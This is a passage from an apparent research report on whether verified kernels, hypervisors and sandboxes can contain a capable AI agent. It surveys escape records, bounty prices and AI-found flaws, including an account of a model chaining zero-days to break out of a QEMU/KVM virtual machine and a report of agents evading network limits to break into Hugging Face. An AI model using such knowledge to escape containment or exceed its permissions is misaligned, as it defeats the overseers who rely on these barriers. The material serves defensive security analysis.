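In January 2018, researchers announced two flaws in processor design, Meltdown and Spectre, which showed that the assumption about hardware was false. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's caches that a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the previous two decades. Spectre let one program make another leak its data, and it affected nearly every fast processor on the market.

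A kernel with no errors in its code could still leak secrets on such a processor. The seL4 proofs remained valid because they concern a mathematical model of the hardware that omits these traces, but the developers still had to add a defense against Meltdown for Intel machines. Integrity relies on the hardware too. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that, in many memory chips, heavy use of one row of cells can flip bits in neighboring rows, even when the kernel has not authorized any change to them.

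A proof holds against an attacker of any skill as long as its assumptions are true, so a capable attacker will attack the assumptions. The outcome depends on whether the attacker understands them better than the builder does. Outsiders did in the case of Meltdown, a flaw that had been in commercial processors for about twenty years before several research groups found it independently within about a year of each other. This supports the builder reading of the matching claim. An AI that understood processors better than their designers might find more flaws of this kind.

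The builder has some advantages, however. The proof's list of assumptions shows where the remaining risk is, whereas an ordinary kernel could fail almost anywhere. The builder can also assume less, for example by choosing a simple processor that doesn't run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Such processors were never vulnerable to Meltdown or Spectre. They are slower, but choosing one requires caution more than exceptional ability.

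Timing channels are harder to avoid because programs that take turns on one processor share its caches. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues published about 2,000 hours of measurements of such channels on seL4. They found that defenses that worked well on older processors worked less well on newer ones.

In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed "time protection", by analogy with the memory protection kernels already provide. Their version of seL4 gives each group of programs its own share of the large cache and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches from one group to another, the kernel clears the smaller caches, which it can't divide, and makes every switch take the same time. The processor is then in the same condition for the next program, whatever the previous one did.

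This works only if the hardware lets the kernel divide or clear everything that the programs share, and tests by some of the same researchers found processors that didn't. In 2021 Nils Wistoff and colleagues added a clearing instruction to an open processor design and closed the channels they had measured, with little loss of speed. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues proved that time protection works in a simplified model of an operating system, provided that the hardware supports it. Two programs running at the same time on different cores can still detect how heavily the other is using the connection to memory. The safest solution is not to run them at the same time, which leaves part of the machine idle.

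Even a perfect kernel will enforce a bad policy if given one. If a firm lets its billing agent write to the customer records, the integrity theorem does not prevent the agent from ruining them. Even a sensible policy is hard to set up by hand, because a system the size of the helicopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights. The seL4 team therefore wrote a tool that takes a diagram of the system's components and generates both the settings and a proof that they match the diagram. The team's proof for the program that applies these settings at startup covered a precise model of the program, but not yet its code.

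The kernel theorems also don't cover the components the builder adds around the kernel. In the helicopter, a cryptographic component controlled which commands reached the flight computer. If it had accepted forged commands, attackers could have taken control without breaking the kernel's isolation. The same problem arises when an AI agent has permission to use a network service.

### Proofs written by AI

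For many years the main obstacle to using such proofs was the work needed to write them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would greatly reduce this work, and that the hard part would become stating what the software should do. It doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

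Published results on real kernels were still modest when Kleppmann wrote this. The best on seL4 was GPT-4's average success rate of 27.06% on 340 selected theorems. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 51.67% on a different set of 660 theorems, using a small model with 7 billion parameters. In both cases people had already stated the theorems and proved the supporting results.

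Proofs of whole kernels followed within months. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days, including building the method from scratch. Even if both authors worked every day, that is about one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4.

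The comparison is rough, because the xv6 project could use tools that didn't exist in 2009. The xv6 proof also doesn't cover confidentiality, so one program might still learn another's secrets. Unlike the original seL4 proof, though, it covers the startup code, the assembly code and several processors running at once, and it doesn't assume the compiler is correct. It also proves that no ordinary program, whatever its code, can corrupt the kernel's memory.

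The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor. The proof has to assume that this model is correct, but a model can be wrong even when the hardware is sound. People designed the overall method and many of the intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

AI has verified other kinds of systems software at a similar scale. Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the library behind the Signal messenger, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. In October, Anthropic announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает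 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, states that these proofs total about 180 million lines and show that the programs tested make no memory errors on any input up to 64 megabytes.

Estimates of the savings vary. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that the model fees for a proof the size of seL4's would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. It multiplies 70,000 to 140,000 separate proof steps by $12.60, the average cost per problem reported for another system on benchmarks. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the 11 person-years spent on seL4 itself would come to $2.2 million, so the saving would be a moderate $0.4 million to $1.3 million.

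Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports a larger gain for security software that AI agents both wrote and verified. Human supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than in comparable verification by hand. But other methods, including tests against known answers and human review, found some defects that the prover could not detect. For much of this software, the proofs established only that it would not fail while running, not that its results would be correct.

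Proofs that are easy to produce weaken the builder reading, because they let people use an AI more capable than themselves to build a barrier without having to trust the AI. An AI trying to leave a hole could hide it in the proof only if the checker had a flaw. Otherwise it would have to put the hole in the specification or the assumptions, which are far shorter than the proof and which people can read. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to check for subtle mistakes.

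### What people actually use

Few of the isolation products in wide use have proofs of this kind. Nobody has published a full proof for the Linux kernel or for any of the main general-purpose hypervisors, such as KVM, Xen, VMware's ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V. The commercial kernel INTEGRITY has a proof that it keeps data separate, which Klein and colleagues describe as weaker than full correctness. seL4 runs mainly in specialized equipment. For example, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its unmodified software for cooperating drones in a virtual machine on seL4, though only in simulation.

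Cloud providers may not need to verify a whole hypervisor, because a small proved core can isolate customers from each other even if the rest has flaws. In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues rebuilt KVM around such a core, with about 3,800 lines of code, and proved that the core protects virtual machines from each other and from the rest of the hypervisor. In December 2025 Amazon announced a similar commercial product, the Nitro Isolation Engine, for servers with its newest processors.

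A firm that rents an ordinary server today probably gets neither. The container around its billing agent depends on the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines of source code. Most of these are drivers and options that a given machine doesn't use, but the rest is still far larger than seL4.

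## The record of sandbox and virtual machine escapes

Ordinary containers and hypervisors come without proofs, so the best evidence of their security comes from attempts to break out of them. Security researchers publish many of their escapes, and contests award prize money for others. At the best-known contest, Pwn2Own, hackers attack fully updated products in front of judges. The makers then have 90 days to release a fix before the organizers publish the flaw.

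These are some of the most important public escapes since 2015:

| Year | Product | Part that failed | Who found it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | QEMU, which simulates hardware for KVM and Xen (VENOM) | Simulated floppy disk controller | Jason Geffner, CrowdStrike | Research |
| 2017 | VMware Workstation | Simulated graphics card and USB controller | Teams from Qihoo 360 and Tencent | Contest |
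| 2019 | VMware Workstation | Simulated USB controller | Amat Cama and Richard Zhu | Contest |
| 2019 | runc, the program that starts Docker containers | Protection of runc's own file on the host | Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski | Research |
| 2021 | Microsoft's Azure Container Instances | An out-of-date copy of runc | Yuval Avrahami, Palo Alto Networks | Research |
| 2024 | runc (Leaky Vessels) | Handling of open files | Rory McNamara, Snyk | Research |
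| 2024 | VMware Workstation | Simulated Bluetooth device | Gwangun Jung and Junoh Lee, Theori | Contest |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Channel between virtual machine and host, and the ESXi kernel | Microsoft | Real attacks |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Simulated network card | Nguyen Hoang Thach, STAR Labs | Contest |
| 2025 | runc (three flaws) | Set-up of special system files | Researchers at several companies | Research |
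| 2026 | VMware ESXi | A memory corruption flaw | Nguyen Hoang Thach, STAR Labs | Contest |
| 2026 | KVM (Januscape) | Memory management | Hyunwoo Kim | Bounty program |
| 2026 | Linux host running virtual machines (PwnEscape) | Networking code in the host's kernel | Paulos Yibelo's team at pwn.ai | Bounty program |

The VMware flaws that Microsoft reported in early 2025 are the only ones in the table that attackers were already using when they came to light. Criminals usually have easier options than escaping a hypervisor. The group TeamTNT, for example, took over many servers by scanning the internet for Docker controls left open. Known escapes in real attacks may therefore be few more because attackers rarely need them than because hypervisors are strong.

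The VENOM flaw had been in QEMU since 2004, and Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). KVM's developers include engineers at Google, Intel and Red Hat, and Kim is probably not more capable than all of them together. A defender can evidently be at least as capable as the attacker and still lose. This is consistent with the claim that a defender must match the AI's capability, because that claim treats matching as necessary but not sufficient. But it suggests that an AI could escape without being more capable than the people who built the barrier.

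The Azure escape required even less, because in 2021 Microsoft's service for running customers' containers still used a 2016 version of runc, with a flaw that runc's maintainers had fixed in 2019. Avrahami showed that a customer could use the flaw as a first step towards taking over other customers' containers. Microsoft had many capable security engineers, but nobody had replaced the old software. Many sandboxes for AI agents also use runc, and Rashidi (2026) points out in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that they inherit this kind of weakness.

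### What an escape is worth

Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report flaws. The prices give a rough idea of how difficult different escapes are. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a program that pays only for previously unknown flaws in KVM. Participants reserve time on a virtual machine and try to reach the host:

| Result | Reward |
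|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Writing anywhere in the host's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading anywhere in the host's memory | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |

Google paid its full $250,000 reward for a KVM escape in 2026. Kim says the escape was based on Januscape, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. Google's reward program excludes flaws in QEMU, Techzine reported, so the top reward covers only the core of the hypervisor. A real attacker could exploit whichever part was easiest, including QEMU.

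Container escapes earn smaller rewards than virtual machine escapes. In 2021 Google offered $50,337 to anyone who could take control of a Linux kernel through a previously unknown flaw, and $31,337 if the flaw had already been patched (Vela, 2021, *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*). Control of the kernel usually gives an attacker control of every container on the machine. At Pwn2Own in 2025, an escape from Docker Desktop earned $60,000, while an escape from the ESXi hypervisor earned $150,000.

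Pwn2Own Berlin's award for ESXi rose to $200,000 in 2026, but that included a bonus for running code in another customer's virtual machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). VMware (2026) confirmed only one successful attack on its products. Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reported that the contest paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 unknown flaws. Breaking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, earned $40,000.

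Prices also depend on what a flaw is worth to the buyer. An attack on Microsoft's email server, Exchange, earned $200,000 at the same contest, although it didn't involve escaping a virtual machine. An escape from the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser earned $175,000 and required four flaws, whereas Thach needed only one for ESXi. Buyers who want to use a flaw may pay more than those who want to fix it. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Microsoft's Hyper-V.

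A government or a successful criminal group could easily afford any of these sums. Most of the prices were set when only a few human experts could do the work. In 2026 Google changed its bounties after a surge of reports written with the help of AI. SecurityWeek reported that payments for individual flaws may fall, even though Google expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

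### Whether a smaller attack surface helps

Unlike a container, a virtual machine (also called a guest) has its own kernel, but a full hypervisor usually has to simulate hardware for it, such as disks, graphics cards and USB ports. The guest can send data to the code that simulates each device.

Amazon's Firecracker keeps the virtual machine's separate kernel but drops most of the emulated devices. Google's gVisor instead puts an imitation kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The contained code sends its system calls to the imitation kernel, which can make only a few dozen kinds of system call to the host.

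In a 2020 paper on Firecracker, Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon compared its size with QEMU's, and their counts appear here with rough figures for the other designs:

| Design | Code in the barrier | What the contained code can reach | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The host's Linux kernel, about 40 million lines, of which any one machine uses a fraction | Most of the kernel's 300 or more system calls (Docker blocks about 44 by default) | Repeated runc escapes, and many flaws in the kernel |
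| QEMU with KVM | Over 1.4 million lines, plus 120,000 for KVM | Devices chosen from a range of more than 40 | VENOM, Januscape and many others |
| Firecracker with KVM | About 50,000 lines, plus the same 120,000 for KVM | Network, disk and a few very simple devices | A few in Firecracker itself, and PwnEscape in the kernel underneath |
| gVisor | Hundreds of thousands of lines | The imitation kernel | A 2018 flaw that let contained code rename files on the host |

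The history fits this ranking fairly well. VENOM and most of the Pwn2Own escapes went through simulated devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Few people who run servers need a virtual floppy disk or Bluetooth, so they lose little when these devices are removed. Removing them also takes no exceptional ability, because the builder doesn't have to know where the flaws are.

Separate kernels have helped as well. In 2026 researchers at Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let code in one container affect others on the same host. E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, says its customers were safe because each sandbox runs its own kernel in a Firecracker virtual machine. E2B has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound.

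The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises that containers alone are not a strong boundary, but much of the software that runs AI agents depends on them. The largest providers typically use designs like Firecracker or gVisor, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. Open-source agents and tools that run on a developer's own machine mostly use Docker, because it is faster and more compatible.

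Lines of code are still a crude measure, as PwnEscape showed. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered rewards from a $1 million pool to anyone who could break its sandbox for AI agents. The top reward for a single flaw was $50,000, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026). The offer came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents got around the network limits on a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, behind a firewall on the host.

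Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the team found the flaw within three days, using the firm's experimental research software. Vercel's chief executive called it a flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), but Yibelo traces it to the Linux kernel's networking code. The flaw let a guest read the host's memory in Vercel's live service. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that the team took full control of a host only in laboratory tests. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covered a later demonstration against Firecracker.

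Vercel had hardened its sandbox beyond the usual standard, and Yibelo could find no misconfiguration. Firecracker gives the guest only a few devices, but that didn't help because the guest's network traffic still passed through the host's kernel. In 2020, Anjali, Tyler Caraza-Harter and Michael Swift had already found that both Firecracker and gVisor ran substantially more of the host kernel's code than ordinary Linux programs did. An attacker can't necessarily influence all of that code, but a builder who counts only Firecracker's 50,000 lines will underestimate the attack surface.

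Some attacks depend on optional features. Januscape threatens hosts that offer nested virtualization, which lets a customer run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Another KVM flaw does too, but only on machines with AMD processors. In November, researchers used it to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). Turning off nested virtualization should protect providers from both flaws, but some customers need it.

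Extra barriers bring flaws of their own. Firecracker's jailer program is meant to contain an attacker who has already escaped the virtual machine. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host.

An agent may not have to leave the virtual machine to send data out. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security firm AIR had found a flaw in Vercel's network filter that let code send data to addresses outside the allowlist, although the virtual machine itself still worked. Vercel had already written, when it announced its challenge, that an agent needs only "one network path" that the builder failed to consider.

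### Flaws found by AI

AI systems are now finding flaws in isolation software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes one that Anthropic's model found in a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that simulates the machine. The paper does not name the product because the flaw had not yet been fixed.

The product's programmers used a memory-safe language, which normally stops a program from writing outside its own memory. Such languages allow exceptions, and a virtual machine monitor needs some because it deals directly with hardware. The flaw was in one of these exceptions, and it let a guest write to host memory it should not have been able to reach. It would have been easy to crash the host this way, but Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working escape.

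A bulletin from the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), describes a similar flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. The flaw affects only users who have turned on an optional way of connecting devices, and taking over the host would require further unusual settings. AWS had fixed versions ready and said that none of its own services were affected. This may or may not be the flaw that Carlini and colleagues described, which they said had no fix.

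Mythos Preview did better against web browsers. In one case it combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A working attack on the engine is only a step towards a sandbox escape, but because both models had the same target, the result is good evidence that a more capable system will break more of the same software.

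Other teams got mixed results. The security firm Cyera trained language models for the purpose, and they independently found a flaw in VirtualBox's simulated graphics card. Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* reports an attack that crashed the hypervisor but no full escape. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026), published three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, presents a working escape from virtual machines on Apple computers. The firm Calif produced it by pairing leading models with human experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the models did.

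Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) describes the most direct test. An engineer at the security firm asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU and KVM virtual machine on a personal development computer. The engineer expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine, so the agent ran outside it and sent commands in.

After about an hour, the host computer froze. The agent had noticed that the host was vulnerable to Januscape, which had become public a few weeks earlier, and had written its own attack. The engineer counts this as an escape, but the attack only crashed the host.

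The engineer then installed the latest kernel that the Linux distribution offered, but the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to a network. The engineer had not known what libslirp was. The agent combined two flaws that libslirp's developers had already fixed, but the distribution had not passed on either fix, and one of the flaws had never had an entry in the public list of security flaws.

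For the last attempt, the engineer rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and left out every feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches. The engineer had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, and one approach exploited this but was too unreliable. The agent eventually escaped by combining three zero-days with a KVM flaw that Linux's developers had fixed without realizing it was a security problem.

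The libslirp escape is weak evidence for the builder reading of the matching claim, since a more diligent distribution would have prevented it. The last escape is much stronger evidence. The engineer, a security professional, was running up-to-date virtualization software with a reduced attack surface, and the agent still found flaws that nobody had reported. But GPT 5.6-Cyber failed to escape from Firecracker. It only froze the machine again, using kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, though the engineer thought the model might have succeeded with more time. One run against each target is too little to measure the difference, but the same attacker did fail against the smaller barrier.

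Fixes have lagged behind discoveries. When Trail of Bits published its account, two of the three zero-days were still unpatched. Linux's developers had fixed the third, but the fix had not yet reached the stable kernel versions that most people run. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Developers have had little time to act on the newest reports, so the final share should be higher. The flaws whose details are public include the one in Firecracker, one in runc that let a container image write to the host's files, and a critical one in a program that runs sandboxed WebAssembly code.

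Anthropic also had a large backlog of unreported possible flaws, because human review is the slowest step. Builders can use the same models to find flaws, but a flaw stays open until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

### What the public record leaves out

Anyone who wants to keep using an escape has good reason to hide it. In January 2026 the security firm Huntress described tools for breaking out of VMware's ESXi. The tools probably used flaws that VMware had disclosed in March 2025, but dates in the files suggest that somebody had begun building them by February 2024. If so, an attacker may have been able to escape for about a year with no sign of it in the public record. Cloud providers may also have dealt with incidents they never announced.

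The number of known flaws in a product depends partly on how many people look for them. Pwn2Own has offered large prizes for breaking VMware's products for years, while few people try to break a sandbox that has few users and offers no reward. A short list of flaws is therefore a poor reason to prefer an obscure product. Code sandboxes made for AI are mostly new, and some are much weaker than a virtual machine. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, reported an escape in 2026 from one called Terrarium, which tried to confine code using the rules of a programming language. The escaping code gained administrator rights in the container around the sandbox.

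Until 2025 nearly all the attackers were human, and few people had the skill to break a hypervisor. Those people took 16 years to find Januscape, a flaw in KVM, and AI systems may search much faster. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The runs turned up a flaw that had been there for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings.

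## Attacker and defender advantages

According to an old saying in computer security, a defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs to find only one. If this holds for sandboxes, the builder would have to be far better at finding flaws than the AI inside. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, quantified the idea with a story about two people called Paddy and Brian.

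Anderson imagines that Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer that runs Windows 2000. Brian's job is to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. Anderson supposes that Windows has a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would hit it only once in a billion hours on average. A tester would therefore find some bug about every thousand hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for a thousand hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year.

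According to Anderson, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that year but has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are too high by a factor of ten. Ten million hours at one bug per thousand hours comes to 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so Brian's position is worse than Anderson states. For a 90% chance of finding Paddy's bug, Brian would need about 2.3 billion hours, which is 230 years at ten million hours a year.

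Paddy, the attacker, beats Brian, the defender, without having to be cleverer, because there are so many bugs that two people searching separately will almost never find the same one.

Anderson considered several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, which is still far less effort than Brian puts in. One fix might remove many bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common kind of memory error. Or the builder could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson didn't expect this from commercial platforms any time soon, because it would make work harder for the programmers whose applications attract customers.

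A sandbox builder has less need to please those programmers, and in Anderson's model a small core helps the defender a great deal. If the core had 100 bugs instead of a million, each as obscure as before, an attacker would need ten million hours on average to find one. But 10,000 copies of an AI agent, searching at a human tester's pace, would do that much work in six weeks.

### What a builder controls

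Nobody on Brian's side could limit Paddy's hours, whereas an agent can search only for as long as somebody runs it. Whoever contains an agent has several other advantages that an ordinary company with a public network mostly lacks:

| Advantage | Containing an agent | Defending a public network |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the environment | The builder can design the sandbox around one task | The company has old systems it can't easily replace, and has to stay connected to customers and suppliers |
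| Removing features | The builder can leave out whatever the task doesn't need | The company can remove some, but its staff and customers rely on many others |
| Inspecting everything inside | The operator can record every command the agent gives | The company sees only what reaches its own machines |
| Resetting | The operator can erase both the sandbox and the agent's memory after each task | The company can restore its own machines, but the attacker remembers what worked |
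| Switching off | The operator can stop the agent at any moment | The company can disconnect itself, at a cost to its business, but the attacker carries on |

The company's main problem is that it can't control the attacker. It doesn't know who will attack, when, or how many attempts they have already made on similar systems elsewhere.

These advantages shrink as an agent does more useful work. A firm whose agents handle orders all day may be reluctant to switch them off. Resetting the billing agent's sandbox erases anything the agent has learned about the sandbox, but the flaws remain for the next copy of the model to find. The agent also has one advantage over Paddy because it starts inside with permission to run code.

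In *The worst truism in information security*, the software engineer Alex Gaynor rejects the saying that an attacker needs to find only one hole, and argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it is worth. On this view, even a flawed sandbox is useful because it may force an attacker to combine several flaws, and monitoring gives the defender more chances to stop the attack. This argument is convincing for criminals, who can choose an easier target. It fits an AI less well, because an AI trying to leave its sandbox has no easier target and doesn't pay for its own computing. However, the operator does pay for that computing and can refuse to buy more.

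### Whether flaws run out

Brian's task would become easier if there were fewer flaws left to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs of this in a public database. The main analysis grouped 1,391 flaws by the year the faulty software first appeared. If the flaws were running out, people should have found fewer of them in each group as the software aged. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the one from 1999 showed a clear decline. Rescorla could not rule out that people would go on finding flaws at the same rate indefinitely. Even a calculation that exaggerated the decline gave the flaws a half-life of roughly three years.

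In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter replied with more precise data on a single system, OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first. They searched its source code to find when each flaw was introduced. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in the earliest version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the study. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

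In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended this work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both had become more secure, although the developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Flaws therefore seem to run out in carefully maintained software, as long as developers don't add new ones too quickly.

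Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. The 68% is also best read as a share of the flaws that searchers of the time were likely to find. This limit became obvious only in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which had been there for most of their study and for two decades afterwards. A more capable searcher may find many more flaws in software where the earlier searchers would find almost none.

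A builder who can't find every flaw might still hope to find the same ones as the attacker. In 2017 the research organization RAND studied how often this happens, using 207 attack programs that a private group had built around zero-days over 14 years. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reported that the flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter of them lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The share that somebody else found and made public was small:

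| Period | Share of the group's flaws that others found and published |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.7% |
| All 14 years | 40% |

Ablon points out that low rates like these could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find. The study covers one group's collection, and a zero-day seller named Brown, quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, put a zero-day's average life nearer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised another problem, that a flaw becoming public is not the same as a secret adversary finding it.

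RAND's results still fit Anderson's story well. If a builder's testers differ from the attacker as much as RAND's group differed from the rest of the world, a year of their work will fix only a small share of the flaws the attacker knows about. Two copies of the same AI model are much more alike, so they should find many more of the same flaws.

### When more searching favors the defender

AI lets attackers and defenders alike search harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out who gains when both increase their efforts. In their model a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. Neither can find more than N. On average the attacker ends up with

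A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If the system has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same flaws. The attacker does best when each side finds half. Beyond that point, the defender has found most of the flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. An invader can go around a wall that covers half the border, so building the other half much more than doubles the protection.

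The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that flaws don't get harder to find as fewer remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the general pattern survives more realistic assumptions, and that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. They thought this overlap might happen as people relied more on automated tools. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous but expected it to favor defense in the long run, provided that defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

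In this model, the defender doesn't have to keep pace with the attacker. Once the defender has found all 100 flaws, the attacker gets nothing, however long or cleverly it searches. If the defender has found 90, even an attacker who finds every flaw can use only the remaining ten. But Brian, the defender, finds only about 1% of the flaws in Windows in a year. At that level, more searching by both sides helps Paddy, the attacker.

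An agent may need only one usable flaw to escape a sandbox, so cutting the number from 25 to nine may not help the builder much. The builder needs to remove every flaw, which is far more realistic for a small barrier. If testers have a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, they have about a 0.003% chance of finding all of them in a barrier with 100 flaws, and a 59% chance in a barrier with five.

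Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that both sides draw on the same 100 flaws. If the AI could find another 20 that the builder's testers would never notice, the testers could search until they found nothing more and wrongly conclude that the barrier was sound, and spending more hours on the search would not help them.

### AI as a tool for defenders

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested how well automated systems can find and fix software flaws. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43. They had found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal a year earlier.

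Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put total computing costs at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams then competed for bonus prizes by working on important software and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

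The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could tell that the systems had missed nine. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real hypervisor. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that have survived years of human attention.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reported that the organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

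Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. By the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

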